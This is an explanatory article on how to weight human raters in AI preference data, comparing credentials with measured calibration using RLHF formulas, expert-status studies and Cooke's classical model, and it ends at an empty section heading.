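# Weighting AI Feedback Raters by Credentials or by Demonstrated Calibration

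## How a rater's weight enters preference data

Companies that build language models train and test them partly on many thousands of human judgments. Typically, a rater reads two answers to the same question and marks the better one. Raters disagree, and some are right more often than others, so someone has to decide each rater's weight, meaning how much that person's judgment counts. The simplest choice is to give every rater the same weight.

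Developers who want to weight raters unequally can use two kinds of evidence, credentials and measured performance. A credential is a sign of expertise that a rater already has, independently of the task, such as a degree, licence, job, publications or reputation among peers. Measured performance is how well the rater did on earlier or embedded questions whose answers the organisers know or will soon know. Researchers call these seed questions, and data-labelling firms call them golden questions.

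The problem is older than AI. In *Optimizing group judgmental accuracy in the presence of interdependencies*, Shapley and Grofman (1984) asked how a group should pool the votes of members who are not equally competent. They described assessing each member's competence from a track record or, where none exists, from the other experts' ratings. The second method comes close to using reputation as a credential.

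### From a comparison to a trained model

Preference data are records of which of two or more outputs raters judged better. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, take an example from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback on many language models. Asked who the president of South Africa is, Flan-T5-XXL answered Jacob Zuma, while GPT-4 answered Cyril Ramaphosa and advised checking a recent source. The rater preferred GPT-4's answer, and the resulting record holds the question, the preferred answer and the rejected one.

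Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the standard way to train on such records. Developers start with a model trained to imitate good answers written by people. They then collect comparisons, because people find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one. They use the comparisons to train a reward model, a second network that gives any answer a single numerical score. Finally, they train the language model to produce answers that score highly, with a penalty that keeps it close to the starting model.

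The link between scores and comparisons is usually the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952. If the reward model gives answer A the score r(A) and answer B the score r(B), then

P(a rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))).

If two answers have equal scores, the formula gives each a 50% chance of being chosen. A one-point lead raises an answer's chance to 73%, and a two-point lead raises it to 88%. Only the difference matters, so adding ten points to every score doesn't change these probabilities. Training adjusts the scores to make the raters' choices as probable as possible. For each comparison, the loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the formula assigns to the rater's choice. If one answer leads by two points, the loss is 0.13 when the rater chose that answer and 2.13 when the rater chose the other, so the second case changes the scores much more.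 Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a popular shortcut, applies the same formula to the language model itself and needs no separate reward model.

This formula gives every comparison the same weight, regardless of who made the choice. A rater who labels 2,000 pairs therefore has ten times the influence of one who labels 200.

### Where developers set a rater's influence

A developer can change a rater's influence at three points: when admitting people to the pool, when combining several labels of the same pair, and when computing the training loss. A public dataset from the chip company Nvidia shows all three. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes how Nvidia collected 40,476 comparisons from more than 6,400 raters in 77 countries and regions.

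Admission depended on credentials. Raters of science and mathematics questions needed a relevant degree, raters of code needed software engineering work experience, and raters of other languages needed fluency. HelpSteer, an earlier dataset in the series, used a test instead. Candidates took a training course and did trial assignments, and only those who passed could join. Both methods are crude, since they give everyone outside the pool a weight of zero and don't determine how to weight the raters inside it relative to each other.

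Three to five raters then judged each pair on a scale from −3 (the first response is much better) to 3 (the second is much better). Nvidia's team kept the three scores that agreed most, averaged them and rounded. If four raters give 2, 2, 1 and −3, the team drops the −3 and records a 2. The rater who gave the −3 has no influence on that pair, whatever their degree, even if only they noticed a mistake in the second response.

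This filtering makes the dataset's high inter-rater agreement hard to interpret. Agreement corrected for chance was 0.89, where 1 is perfect, and Wang and colleagues attribute this to a combination of strict recruitment, quality control and the removal of outlying scores. Removing outlying scores raises agreement by construction. The science and code subsets, which had stricter entry requirements for raters, reached 0.894 and 0.897, while the general subset reached 0.896 without them. These figures are weak evidence about whether the specialists were more often right, because the tasks differ and the filter had already removed most dissent.

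At the last point, the developer multiplies each comparison's loss by a number. A multiplier of zero removes the comparison, as Nvidia's team in effect did with pairs whose average rounded to zero. Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, object that ordinary methods treat a 3–2 vote like a 5–0 vote. They estimate each rater's reliability from the pattern of agreement, then use that estimate to help decide which answer counts as preferred and to help set a multiplier that runs from one half, for an evenly split vote, towards one. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) instead proposes a multiplier for each rater, based on how consistently the person answers when the same question is asked again later, reworded or in a different order.

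Liu, Shi and Sun describe a related approach, which multiplies the score difference in the Bradley–Terry formula by a number β for each rater. When one answer scores one point higher, a rater with β = 2 picks it 88% of the time, a rater with β = 1 picks it 73% of the time, and a rater with β = 0 picks at random. In training, β acts much like a weight. When two answers have equal scores, a comparison from the β = 2 rater pushes the scores apart twice as hard as one from the β = 1 rater. A single β per rater is crude, though, because the same person may be reliable on one kind of question and careless on another.

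### Calibration, accuracy and informativeness

A rater can give a probability that answer A is correct instead of only picking an answer. Accuracy is the share of pairs on which the rater favours the correct answer. Calibration is how closely the stated probabilities match observed frequencies. If a rater is well calibrated, answers they call 70% likely to be correct are correct about 70% of the time. Informativeness is how much the rater's judgments narrow the possibilities.

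A rater can be perfectly calibrated and still not be useful. In *Calibeating*, Foster and Hart (2022) give the example of weather that alternates daily between rain and sun. A forecaster who says 50% every day is perfectly calibrated, and so is one who says 100% and 0% on the right days, but only the second is useful. They split a forecaster's total error, the Brier score, into a calibration score and a refinement score. The calibration score is the average squared gap between the stated probabilities and the observed frequencies. The refinement score is the variation in outcomes that remains among cases given the same probability. The table applies this split to four imaginary raters, each judging 100 pairs in which A is correct half the time. Lower scores are better.

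| The rater's behaviour | Accuracy | Calibration score | Refinement score | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Says 50% on every pair | 50%, if forced to choose | 0 | 0.250 | 0.250 |
| Says 90% for the favoured answer, right on 90 pairs | 90% | 0 | 0.090 | 0.090 |
| Says 99% for the favoured answer, right on 90 pairs | 90% | 0.008 | 0.090 | 0.098 |
| Says 75% for the favoured answer, right on all 100 | 100% | 0.063 | 0 | 0.063 |

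The rater who says 75% and is always right is badly underconfident but still has the best total. An organiser who notices the habit can remove the remaining error by reading each 75% as 100%. No such correction is possible for the rater who says 50% every time, because those reports carry no information. Foster and Hart also cite a 1998 theorem showing that a forecaster who knows nothing about weather can guarantee good calibration in the long run, whatever the weather does. They advise testing experts by the Brier score and not by calibration alone. Cooke's classical model, an older method for weighting experts by their answers to seed questions, also scores informativeness along with calibration.

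Accuracy ignores confidence, so it doesn't distinguish between the two raters in the table who are right on 90 pairs. The Brier score does, and it gives raters no reason to exaggerate or hedge. It is a proper scoring rule, which means that a person expects the best score by reporting their true probability. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, devised the score at the US Weather Bureau because forecasters were "playing the system", choosing forecasts for their effect on the score.

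For a question with two outcomes, the Brier loss is the squared gap between the reported probability and the truth, which is 1 or 0. If a rater believes that A is correct with probability 0.7 and reports 0.7, the loss is 0.09 if A is correct and 0.49 if it is not, so the expected loss is 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. Reporting 0.9 raises the expected loss to 0.25, the same as reporting 0.5, which expresses no opinion. In general, a rater who believes p and reports q has an expected loss of p(1 − p) + (q − p)², which is smallest when q equals p. (Brier's original version adds the squared gaps for both outcomes, which doubles these figures.) If the loss were the plain distance from the truth, the rater would do better by exaggerating, because reporting 0.7 would give an expected loss of 0.42 and reporting 1 would give 0.30.

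A good scoring formula does not by itself make scores comparable. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025), a paper on testing AI forecasters, gives an example with 50 even-odds questions and 50 about events that happen 5% of the time.

A rater who predicts every rare event perfectly but only guesses on the even-odds questions scores 0.125. A rater who has no insight into rare events but does moderately better than guessing on the even-odds questions scores about 0.10, and looks better because lower scores are better. Raters usually work on different batches, so a difference in their scores may only reflect the questions they were given. Errors in the answer key also distort scores. If the key is wrong on one question in ten, a rater who is 90% sure gets the best expected score by reporting 82%.

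All of this requires raters to state a probability, which an ordinary preference click doesn't record. A click from someone who is 51% sure looks the same as a click from someone who is 99% sure. The 88% in the Bradley–Terry formula is calculated from the fitted scores, not reported by a rater. Nvidia's scale from −3 to 3 records how much better one answer is, not how sure the rater is, and a rater can be certain that one answer is slightly better. The ratings also seem to depend on the raters' employer. Raters from the firm Scale AI tended to give clear verdicts and raters from the firm Translated mild ones, which Wang and colleagues think may be due to the firms' training or to easier questions.

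Clicks on golden questions show only a rater's accuracy, so the developer must also collect confidence to measure calibration. *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration* (2026), an image-labelling study with 480 participants, did this by adding an "unsure" option, which spared participants from inventing a number.

### The best weight when accuracy is known

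Accuracy is enough for the simplest weighting problem. A question has two possible answers, one of them correct, and beforehand each is equally likely. Raters answer independently, and a given rater is correct with probability p. Nitzan and Paroush (1982), in *Optimal Decision Rules in Uncertain Dichotomous Choice Situations*, and Shapley and Grofman showed that the group is right most often under a weighted vote in which each rater's weight is

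log(p / (1 − p)).

Under Bayes' rule, a vote from a rater who picks the better answer with probability p = 0.9 multiplies the odds in favour of that answer by 0.9/0.1 = 9, and a vote from a rater with p = 0.6 multiplies them by 1.5. These factors multiply when votes are independent, so their logarithms add, and the logarithm is the rater's weight. A rater at p = 0.5 gets a weight of zero. Below 0.5 the weight is negative, and a vote for A counts as evidence for B. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) has the same turning point on a different scale, with a reliability for each comparison. A reliability of 1 leaves the comparison as it stands, 1/2 makes it uninformative, and anything lower reverses it.

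Three raters, an expert with an accuracy of 0.9 and two others with accuracies of 0.6, are right 79.2% of the time under majority vote. Under the optimal weights, the group always follows the expert, whose odds of being right are 9, because the two weaker raters together reach odds of only 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25. The group is then right 90% of the time. If the supposed expert's accuracy is really 0.6, following that rater gives 60%, while a majority vote would give 64.8%.

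The gain requires only a rough estimate of p. With two colleagues at 0.6, the expert should overrule them whenever the expert's accuracy exceeds about 69%, the point at which the odds reach 2.25. Following a true 0.9 expert gains 10.8 percentage points over the majority, while following a supposed expert who is no more accurate than the colleagues loses 4.8. If those are the only two possibilities, deferring improves expected accuracy once the chance that the expertise is real exceeds about 31%. A fairly unreliable credential could meet that threshold, but not if its holders were hardly ever better than their colleagues. How often they are better is an empirical question.

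Weaker raters can improve a group's accuracy. Shapley and Grofman take five people with accuracies of 0.9, 0.9, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.6. Either of the best two alone is right 90% of the time, and a simple majority is right 87.7% of the time. With optimal weights the group is right 92.7% of the time, because the three weaker members decide the outcome when the two strong ones disagree. Many different sets of weights produce exactly this result, so rough estimates of the weights often do as well as exact ones.

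Small tests are a more serious problem. *Consistency of weighted majority votes* (Berend and Kontorovich, 2013) studies what happens when organisers must estimate p from past answers, and finds that no rule is best for every set of true accuracies. If organisers use the observed share of correct answers as p, a rater with five right out of five gets an infinite weight. A rater whose true accuracy is 0.6 will get all five right about 8% of the time, so about eight in a pool of 100 such raters would get infinite weight. For small samples, the paper analyses a less extreme weight, the observed accuracy minus one half, which limits these errors but also gives up much of the benefit of an outstanding rater.

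The other weak assumption is that raters make mistakes independently. If the two raters at 0.6 always make the same mistakes, perhaps because they learned from the same guide, they outvote the expert whenever they disagree with the expert, and the majority's accuracy falls from 79.2% to 60%. Shapley and Grofman suggest treating them as a single voter. That requires knowing which raters make the same mistakes, which can't be determined from individual accuracy scores.

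### Questions of fact and questions of value

The theorem also applies only to questions that have a correct answer. Nitzan and Paroush describe people with "identical objectives but with possibly different abilities", which fits a factual question such as who is president of South Africa. It fits poorly for a value-laden question, one whose answer depends partly on what matters or what is acceptable. Suppose a user asks for a joke about a religion, and one model writes a mild one while another declines. Two raters may agree about what the joke says and how believers would take it, yet disagree about which response is better, without either making a mistake that a golden question could expose.

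Many comparisons involve both fact and judgment. Nvidia's code raters had to consider whether a program was correct, which is a matter of fact, and also whether it had enough comments and followed good style. How much readability should count against correctness is a matter of judgment, and a rater's single click does not record which consideration decided the choice. Wang and colleagues trained a reward model only on these comparisons, and it picked the better answer in just 54.8% of the coding problems in JudgeBench, a test where only correctness counts. They suspect the raters' attention to style was the reason.

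Raters can confuse what is true with what they prefer without noticing. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that a rater may reward confidence even when the answer is wrong. *Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (2026) argues that people mix up moral and factual claims and find convenient claims more probable. It proposes judging factual accuracy by calibration benchmarks and forecasting scores instead of raters' approval. This works only for the parts of a question that have a correct answer.

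*How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) observes that preference tasks typically have no "true label", because raters may legitimately want different things, and proposes checking raters against their own earlier answers. Peer prediction instead scores a rater by how well their report predicts other people's reports. Such methods can catch carelessness, but whether they measure anything more depends on the rater's role. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) distinguishes raters who extend the designers' own judgment, raters who supply evidence, and raters who have authority as a sample of the public.

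Where no correct choice exists, Shapley and Grofman allow the theorem to treat the choice that an infinitely large electorate would make as correct. The weights then reflect how often each person agrees with the majority. Someone who sincerely sides with the minority on four questions out of five has p = 0.2 and a weight of −1.39, so the formula counts that person's votes for the side they oppose. This is sound for forecasting majority opinion, but it is a perverse way to give people a say.

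Weighting raters equally does not avoid the issue. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that fitting one Bradley–Terry score to people who want different things can act as a hidden social welfare function, a rule for combining many people's wants into one ranking, and that DPO has the same problem. Liu, Shi and Sun therefore want developers to decide first whether they mean to estimate the preferences of the average person, of a particular group, or of each user separately.

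## Do credentials predict accuracy? The expert-status workshops

In *Expert Status and Performance* (2011), Burgman, McBride and colleagues tested whether an expert's standing predicts accuracy, using 123 professionals in fields such as medicine, veterinary science and ecology. They use the term "social expectation hypothesis" for the usual assumption that better-qualified, more experienced and more highly regarded experts give better answers about facts in their field.

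### Six workshops

Each expert attended one of six workshops in Australia and New Zealand in 2010, in groups of 13 to 25. The organisers chose people for their training and technical experience, but every group included someone with no years of relevant experience and someone with at least 37.

Participants first introduced themselves, taking about a minute each in the workshops where most were strangers. Then they privately rated everyone in the room, including themselves, from 0 (no expertise) to 10 (highly expert), based on how well they expected each person to answer test questions about the topic. In this study, a person's status is the average rating they received from the others.

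Each workshop's test had five to ten factual questions, with answers taken from sources such as unpublished experiments and regulators' databases. For each question, participants gave the lowest and highest realistic values, a best guess, and their confidence that the range contained the truth. They then saw each other's answers, in most cases discussed them, and answered again in private.

Only the best guess counted towards accuracy. Burgman and colleagues put each question on a scale from 0 to 1, running from the lowest to the highest value among the group's guesses and the true answer. If a guess lies at r and the truth at x, the error is

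|log₁₀((1 + r) / (1 + x))|,

and a person's score is the average error over all questions. Suppose the scale runs from 0 to 100 tonnes and the truth is 20. A guess of 50 then has an error of 0.10 and a guess of 100 an error of 0.22. The method gives questions about large and small quantities similar influence. Its drawback is that one wild guess stretches the scale and makes everyone else's errors on that question look alike.

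### High agreement on status, weak links to accuracy

The table shows how status correlated with other measures, with the number of people in brackets. A correlation of 1 is a perfect match and 0 means no linear relationship. In the last two columns, a negative figure means people with higher status made smaller errors.

| Workshop | Years of experience | Publications | Qualifications | Own rating | Error before discussion | Error after discussion |
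|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Biosecurity and quarantine | 0.55 (20) | 0.35 (21) | 0.56 (21) | 0.68 (21) | −0.39 (21) | 0.12 (21) |
| 2. Biosecurity | 0.49 (19) | 0.59 (21) | 0.06 (20) | 0.68 (24) | 0.22 (24) | −0.01 (24) |
| 3. Frog biology | 0.51 (13) | −0.12 (13) | 0.02 (13) | 0.85 (13) | 0.19 (13) | −0.47 (13) |
| 4. Public health | 0.59 (25) | 0.50 (25) | 0.49 (25) | 0.90 (25) | −0.36 (25) | −0.15 (25) |
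| 5. Risk analysis | 0.84 (20) | 0.31 (17) | 0.20 (20) | 0.85 (20) | −0.31 (20) | −0.44 (20) |
| 6. Weed ecology | 0.62 (14) | 0.29 (14) | 0.07 (14) | 0.94 (14) | −0.37 (14) | −0.33 (14) |

People agreed closely about who the experts were, even after one-minute introductions, and their ratings followed seniority more than anything else. Status was a poor guide to accuracy, though. Nine of its twelve correlations with error were in the expected direction, but none was statistically significant.

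These workshops could easily have missed a modest relationship, because in a group of 20 a correlation has to reach about 0.44 to count as significant. Averaged over all six workshops, weighted by size, the correlation is −0.18 in both rounds, just short of significance. If status and accuracy both follow a bell curve, a correlation of that size means the higher-status member of a random pair is more accurate about 56% of the time. Short tests also make any real relationship look weaker. If half the variation in scores was luck, the true correlation would be about 0.25 in size, and the 56% would rise to 58%.

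Burgman and colleagues conclude that qualifications and experience are also poor guides to accuracy, although they publish correlations with accuracy only for peer ratings. Their inference is reasonable for experience, which the ratings followed closely, but weaker for qualifications, which had almost no connection with the ratings in three workshops.

The simple average of a group's answers did about as well as or better than its best-regarded member in every workshop except the fifth, where that member was slightly ahead. This comparison favours the group because it uses the group's answers from after discussion but the individual's from before, and discussion improved average accuracy in every workshop. In the frog workshop, several of the most experienced people improved most, which is why the correlation there changed sign. Raters who label alone would miss the benefit of discussion.

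Burgman and colleagues also write that the only way to identify the accurate people in each group "is to test participants". Their workshops don't show that such a test would work. Scores on tests this short depend a lot on luck, and the paper doesn't report whether scores on some questions predicted scores on others.

In *Predicting Experimental Results*, DellaVigna and Pope (2016) asked 208 academics, mostly economists and psychologists, to predict how much effort online workers would put into a task under 15 different incentives. Academic rank, citations, field and having published on the topic did not improve accuracy, and full professors were, if anything, less accurate than assistant professors. Accuracy on a single question, however, did predict accuracy on the rest. Academics whose prediction for one simple incentive was 100 points closer to the truth were on average 9 points closer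 on the others, and non-experts were 30 points closer. Because a single question is a very noisy test, 9 points is a modest but real signal.

A later exercise with 58 experts on the Great Barrier Reef had a similar result. Some individuals beat their group's average, but Hemming, Hanea and colleagues report in *Weighting and Aggregating Expert Ecological Judgements* that nobody could have identified them by their credentials.

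### Knowing more without being better calibrated

The results so far concern the accuracy of best guesses. McBride, Fidler and Burgman (2012) also measured calibration in *Evaluating the accuracy and calibration of expert predictions under uncertainty*. They gave ecologists from four subfields the introductions and methods of papers still in press and asked them to predict the results. The experts' 80% intervals, which should contain the true value 80% of the time, contained it only 49–65% of the time. The students' intervals contained it 76% of the time, though students took part in only one of the case studies. The experts' best guesses were more accurate than the students' on average, but the best students beat the worst experts. Experience, publications and self-rated expertise again had no consistent relationship with performance.

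An organiser who scored these people on calibration alone would give the students more weight, and one who scored best guesses would favour the experts. McKenzie, Liersch and Yaniv (2008), in *Overconfidence in interval estimates*, explain how the two measures can differ. They asked 92 students at the University of California, San Diego, and 43 information technology professionals for 90% intervals on 20 questions about the university and 20 about the technology industry. Each group was expert on one half of the questions and novice on the other, so age or general education could not explain the results. Experts' intervals were centred closer to the truth, which raises the hit rate, but they were also narrower, which lowers it. The two effects cancelled out, so experts and novices were about equally overconfident.

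Suppose a novice's guesses have a typical error (standard deviation) of 20, and the novice gives intervals that extend 15 either side of each guess. An expert's errors and intervals are half as large. If errors follow a bell curve, both people's intervals contain the true value about 55% of the time, although the expert knows far more. McKenzie and colleagues compare two estimates for a house that sells for $500,000. A range of $480,000 to $520,000 is much more useful to a buyer than one of $200,000 to $800,000, although both contain the sale price.

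This overconfidence can be corrected, like the underconfidence of the rater who says 75% and is always right. Under the same bell-curve assumption, widening the ecologists' intervals by between 40% and 95% would raise their hit rate to 80%. The organiser needs questions with known answers to find out how much to widen them, and the correction works only if the experts are about equally overconfident from one question to the next. A degree may be evidence of knowledge, but an organiser who wants usable probabilities still has to test for calibration.

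### Citations as weights

Peer ratings after a one-minute introduction are a crude measure of reputation, whereas citations show how much specialists use each other's work. *On the Performance of Social Network and Likelihood Based Expert Weighting Schemes* (Cooke, ElSaadany and Huang, 2008) tested citation-based weights on seven panels of four to eight experts from a European and American study of nuclear accidents. An expert's weight depended on how many papers by other panel members cited them, excluding self-citations. The method was appealing because counting citations takes much less work than writing and scoring seed questions.

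Cooke and colleagues compared these weights with equal weights and with weights based on performance on seed questions. They scored each combined forecast by multiplying its calibration by its informativeness. Higher total scores, shown here, are better.

| Panel | Seed questions | Citation weights | Equal weights | Performance weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early health effects | 15 | 0.0005 | 0.015 | 0.169 |
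| Radiation dose inside the body | 55 | 0.043 | 0.058 | 0.644 |
| Uptake by soil and plants | 31 | below 0.00001 | below 0.00001 | below 0.00001 |
| Uptake by animals | 8 | 0.285 | 0.199 | 0.840 |
| Fallout in rain | 19 | 0.089 | 0.002 | 0.103 |
| Dry fallout | 14 | 0.061 | 0.0003 | 0.118 |
| Spread through the air | 23 | 0.124 | 0.064 | 0.382 |

Performance weights scored highest on every panel, but this comparison is biased in their favor because the method tunes them to the same seed questions used to score them. Comparing citation weights with equal weights is fairer, since neither uses the answers to those questions. Citation weights scored clearly higher than equal weights on four panels and lower on two, and every method failed on the soil panel.

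Citations were an unreliable guide to how well individual experts scored. On the panel about spread through the air, the most-cited expert held 65% of the citation-based weight and was also the best calibrated. On the early health panel, three experts held 87% of the weight, while the expert with the best individual score had no citations from the others and so got no weight. Excluding that person before the exercise would have cut the calibration score of the performance-weighted forecast from 0.39 to 0.02. Cooke and colleagues therefore advise against using citations even to choose who joins a panel. They call the work a first attempt and note that raw citation counts favour older scientists.

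### What credentials are still good for

Nearly everyone in these studies had already passed some test of expertise, and this weakens the case against credentials. Statisticians call the problem restriction of range. Height matters a great deal in basketball, but among professional players, who are nearly all tall, it is a much poorer guide to who plays best. If two traits have a correlation of r in the whole population, and a sample contains only a fraction u of the usual spread in one of them, the correlation in the sample shrinks to about

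ru / √(1 − r² + r²u²).

With r = 0.5 and u = 0.3, the result is 0.17, close to the size of the average in the workshops. A credential could thus separate experts from the public quite well and still look almost useless among experts. The objection is weaker for experience, because experience varied widely in every workshop. Burgman and colleagues accept that, within their own field, experts generally make better factual estimates than laypeople.

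In DellaVigna and Pope's data, rank and citations made no difference to accuracy among the academics, but the academics as a group beat most outsiders. Slate Star Codex's *SSC Journal Club* (2016) lists the average errors as 169 points for professors, 171 for PhD students, 187 for undergraduates, 198 for business students and 271 for online workers. Most of the gain in accuracy came from having some relevant education, and hardly any from the step between PhD student and professor. This supports requiring a degree to join a rater pool, as Nvidia did for its science raters, more than it supports giving professors' labels extra weight within the pool.

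Undergraduates, business students and online workers were as good as the academics at ranking the 15 incentives by effectiveness. They did worse mainly at guessing the overall level of effort. Preference comparisons also involve ranking, so experts' advantage in estimating quantities may not carry over to them. However, laypeople have plenty of experience with what motivates them, and they may be much worse at ranking two proofs or two diagnoses.

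People often have to choose between experts without a test of their accuracy. In *Experts*, the philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001) asks how a novice can reasonably decide between two experts who disagree. He considers five kinds of evidence: the experts' arguments, how many other experts agree with each, appraisals by other experts, signs of bias, and track records. Credentials count as appraisals by other experts, because a degree certifies that established experts were satisfied with the holder's methods and knowledge.

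People trained and certified by the same authorities may therefore share the same mistakes, which would make pooling their judgments less useful. Goldman shows that a second expert's agreement adds evidence only if that expert is more likely to agree with the first when the claim is true than when it is false. If the second expert would agree 80% of the time whether or not the claim is true, the agreement adds nothing. If the second expert would agree 80% of the time when the claim is true and 40% of the time when it is false, the agreement doubles the odds that the claim is true.

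Goldman thinks track records may be the novice's best evidence, and that novices can sometimes check them without becoming experts. For example, hardly anyone today can work out whether there will be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on a given date in 2130, but anyone there that day will be able to see whether a prediction of one was right. Jurors and many others can't gather such records, but they can reason that people trained by proven experts probably have similar abilities. On this account, a credential is indirect evidence of ability, based on the trainers' track records, and an easy way to screen people when testing is impossible.

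Credentials are evidence of accuracy only if there is a real track record behind them. In *Redefining expertise and improving ecological judgment*, Burgman, Carr and colleagues (2011) regard systematic feedback as the most important difference between fields where expertise grows and fields where it doesn't. Weather forecasters learn the next day whether they were right. Psychotherapists, the paper's contrasting example, often don't find out, so their years of practice and respected teachers are weaker evidence that their judgments are accurate.

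## Cooke's classical model: weights earned on questions with known answers

Testing experts, as Burgman and colleagues advise, is useful only if results on some questions predict results on others. In the late 1980s Roger Cooke, a mathematician at Delft University of Technology, built a weighting method on that assumption. In Cooke's classical model, experts answer both seed questions, whose answers are known, and target questions, which the organisers need answered. Each expert's influence on the target questions depends mainly on how they did on the seed questions. Organisers have used the method to study nuclear accidents, food-borne disease and the long eruption on the Caribbean island of Montserrat.

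### From three numbers to a weight

Experts usually answer each question with three numbers, the 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles. An expert who answers 40, 50 and 60 thinks the true value has a 5% chance of being below 40, a 45% chance of being between 40 and 50, a 45% chance of being between 50 and 60, and a 5% chance of being above 60. *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model* (Hanea and Nane, 2021) explains how organisers turn such answers into weights.

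The organisers count how many true values fell into each of the four ranges. Let s₁ to s₄ be the observed shares over N seed questions, and p₁ to p₄ the expected shares, which are 0.05, 0.45, 0.45 and 0.05. The divergence between them is

I(s, p) = s₁ ln(s₁/p₁) + s₂ ln(s₂/p₂) + s₃ ln(s₃/p₃) + s₄ ln(s₄/p₄),

which is zero when they match exactly. If the expert's probabilities are accurate and the questions are independent, 2N × I roughly follows a chi-square distribution with three degrees of freedom, a standard curve in statistics. From this curve, the organisers read a p-value, which is the chance that an expert with accurate probabilities would get a divergence at least this large through bad luck. Cooke calls the p-value the expert's statistical accuracy. Values near 0 are strong evidence that the expert is badly calibrated.

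Experts could do well on this measure by giving very wide ranges, so the model also scores information. The organisers take the span of all the experts' answers, include the true value if they know it, and add 10% at each end. The background distribution spreads probability evenly over this span. An expert's information score for a question is the divergence between their distribution and the background, calculated with the same kind of formula. On a scale from 0 to 100, the answer 40, 50, 60 scores about 1.15, while the wider 30, 50, 70 scores about 0.55. Any concentration of probability raises the score, so 15, 17, 75 also gets about 1.15, because it puts 45% of the probability between 15 and 17.

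An expert's weight is proportional to

statistical accuracy × average information,

or zero if their statistical accuracy is below a cut-off. Suppose that experts A and B each answer 20 seed questions. For A, the true values fall 2, 8, 8 and 2 times in the four ranges. The shares are 0.1, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.1, so

I = 2 × 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.05) + 2 × 0.4 × ln(0.4/0.45) = 0.139 − 0.094 = 0.044,

and 2N × I is 1.78. B is much more overconfident. The counts are 4, 6, 6 and 4, so eight true values lie outside B's 90% intervals, where an accurate expert would expect two. Suppose also that B's information score is twice A's.

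| Expert | Counts | 2N × I | Statistical accuracy | Information | Product | Share of weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2, 8, 8, 2 | 1.78 | 0.62 | 1 | 0.62 | 98.1% |
| B | 4, 6, 6, 4 | 12.45 | 0.006 | 2 | 0.012 | 1.9% |

B would need over 100 times A's information score to get equal weight. Among 322 experts in studies from before 2006, the highest information score was only 15 times the lowest, so statistical accuracy almost always determines which expert gets more weight. With a cut-off of 0.05, B would get no weight.

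Finally, the organisers take a weighted average of the experts' distributions. If A gives a 30% chance that a quantity is below 10 and B gives 80%, the combined chance is 0.981 × 30% + 0.019 × 80%, or about 31%. Averaging the experts' quantiles is easier, but it can produce an interval where neither expert expects the answer to be. If one expert's 90% interval runs from 0 to 1 and another's from 10 to 11, their averaged interval runs from 5 to 6. *A commentary on "how to interpret expert judgment assessments"* (Bamber, Aspinall and Cooke, 2016) tested quantile averaging on 33 studies. In 18 of them, the combined forecast's statistical accuracy was below 0.05.

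### Why honest answers pay in the long run

Cooke (2016), in *Supplementary Online Material for Cross Validation of Classical Model*, proves that the classical model's weight is an asymptotically strictly proper score, so with enough seed questions, experts maximize their expected score only by giving quantiles that match their real beliefs.

Suppose an expert reports narrower ranges than they believe in, to look well informed. The expert would then expect the true values to fall into the four ranges at rates other than 5%, 45%, 45% and 5%. As the number of questions grows, I settles at some figure above zero, so 2N × I keeps growing until the p-value falls below the cut-off and the weight becomes zero. Higher information can't prevent this, because it is bounded and the cut-off removes the whole score. An expert who reports honestly expects a p-value of about one half, however many questions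 there are. The proof needs a cut-off but doesn't determine its value. In practice, the organisers usually try different values and keep the one whose combined forecast scores best on the seed questions.

The guarantee doesn't cover sets of only 10 or 20 questions, where exaggeration might improve a score. The next table shows the results for A and B with different numbers of questions, keeping their shares in the four ranges the same.

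| Seed questions | A's statistical accuracy | B's statistical accuracy | B's share of weight, with twice A's information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.83 | 0.10 | 20% |
| 20 | 0.62 | 0.006 | 2% |
| 40 | 0.31 | 0.00002 | 0.01% |

With ten questions, B passes a cut-off of 0.05 and keeps a fifth of the weight. A's score also falls with more questions, because A's 90% intervals contain the true value only 80% of the time.

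Cooke opposes weighting experts by their total Brier scores, although these scores reward honesty on every answer. If someone says that a coin has a 50% chance of landing heads, their total after 100 tosses is the same whether it lands heads 50 times or 100 times. The classical model would detect the poor calibration in the second case because it compares stated probabilities with frequencies over the whole set. However, it can also penalize a very accurate expert. Hemming and colleagues describe one whose 50% quantile is exactly right on nine questions out of ten. The model counts an exact hit as falling just below that quantile, so the expert's counts across the four ranges could be 1, 9, 0 and 0. The p-value would then be 0.003, and the expert could lose all their weight.

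### Twenty experts on melting ice

A study published in 2019 used the model to estimate how much melting ice sheets will raise sea levels. *Foundational Aspects for Incorporating Dependencies in Copula-Based Bayesian Networks* reproduces one of its target questions, in which experts estimated how many millimetres Greenland's snow accumulation, meltwater run-off and ice discharge would each contribute if the world warmed by 5 °C by 2100. They gave 5%, 50% and 95% values for each part. Nobody will know the answers for decades, so the organisers couldn't weight experts by their results on the target questions.

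The 20 experts also answered 16 seed questions. In *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020) recalculated the weights using only 13 of the 16, in all 560 possible ways. Twelve experts never received any weight. Of the other eight, seven received no weight on some sets of questions and all of it on others, so leaving out three questions could change which expert alone decided the forecast. Cooke and colleagues accept that such tests can support the method in general but not a particular set of weights.

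Experts with zero weight can still affect the result, because their answers help set the range against which the model measures information. In an earlier ice-sheet study, published in 2013, only two experts received any weight. Hanea and Nane report that removing a third expert, whose weight was zero, would have cut the combined forecast's statistical accuracy from 0.7 to 0.3.

### Do the weights work on new questions?

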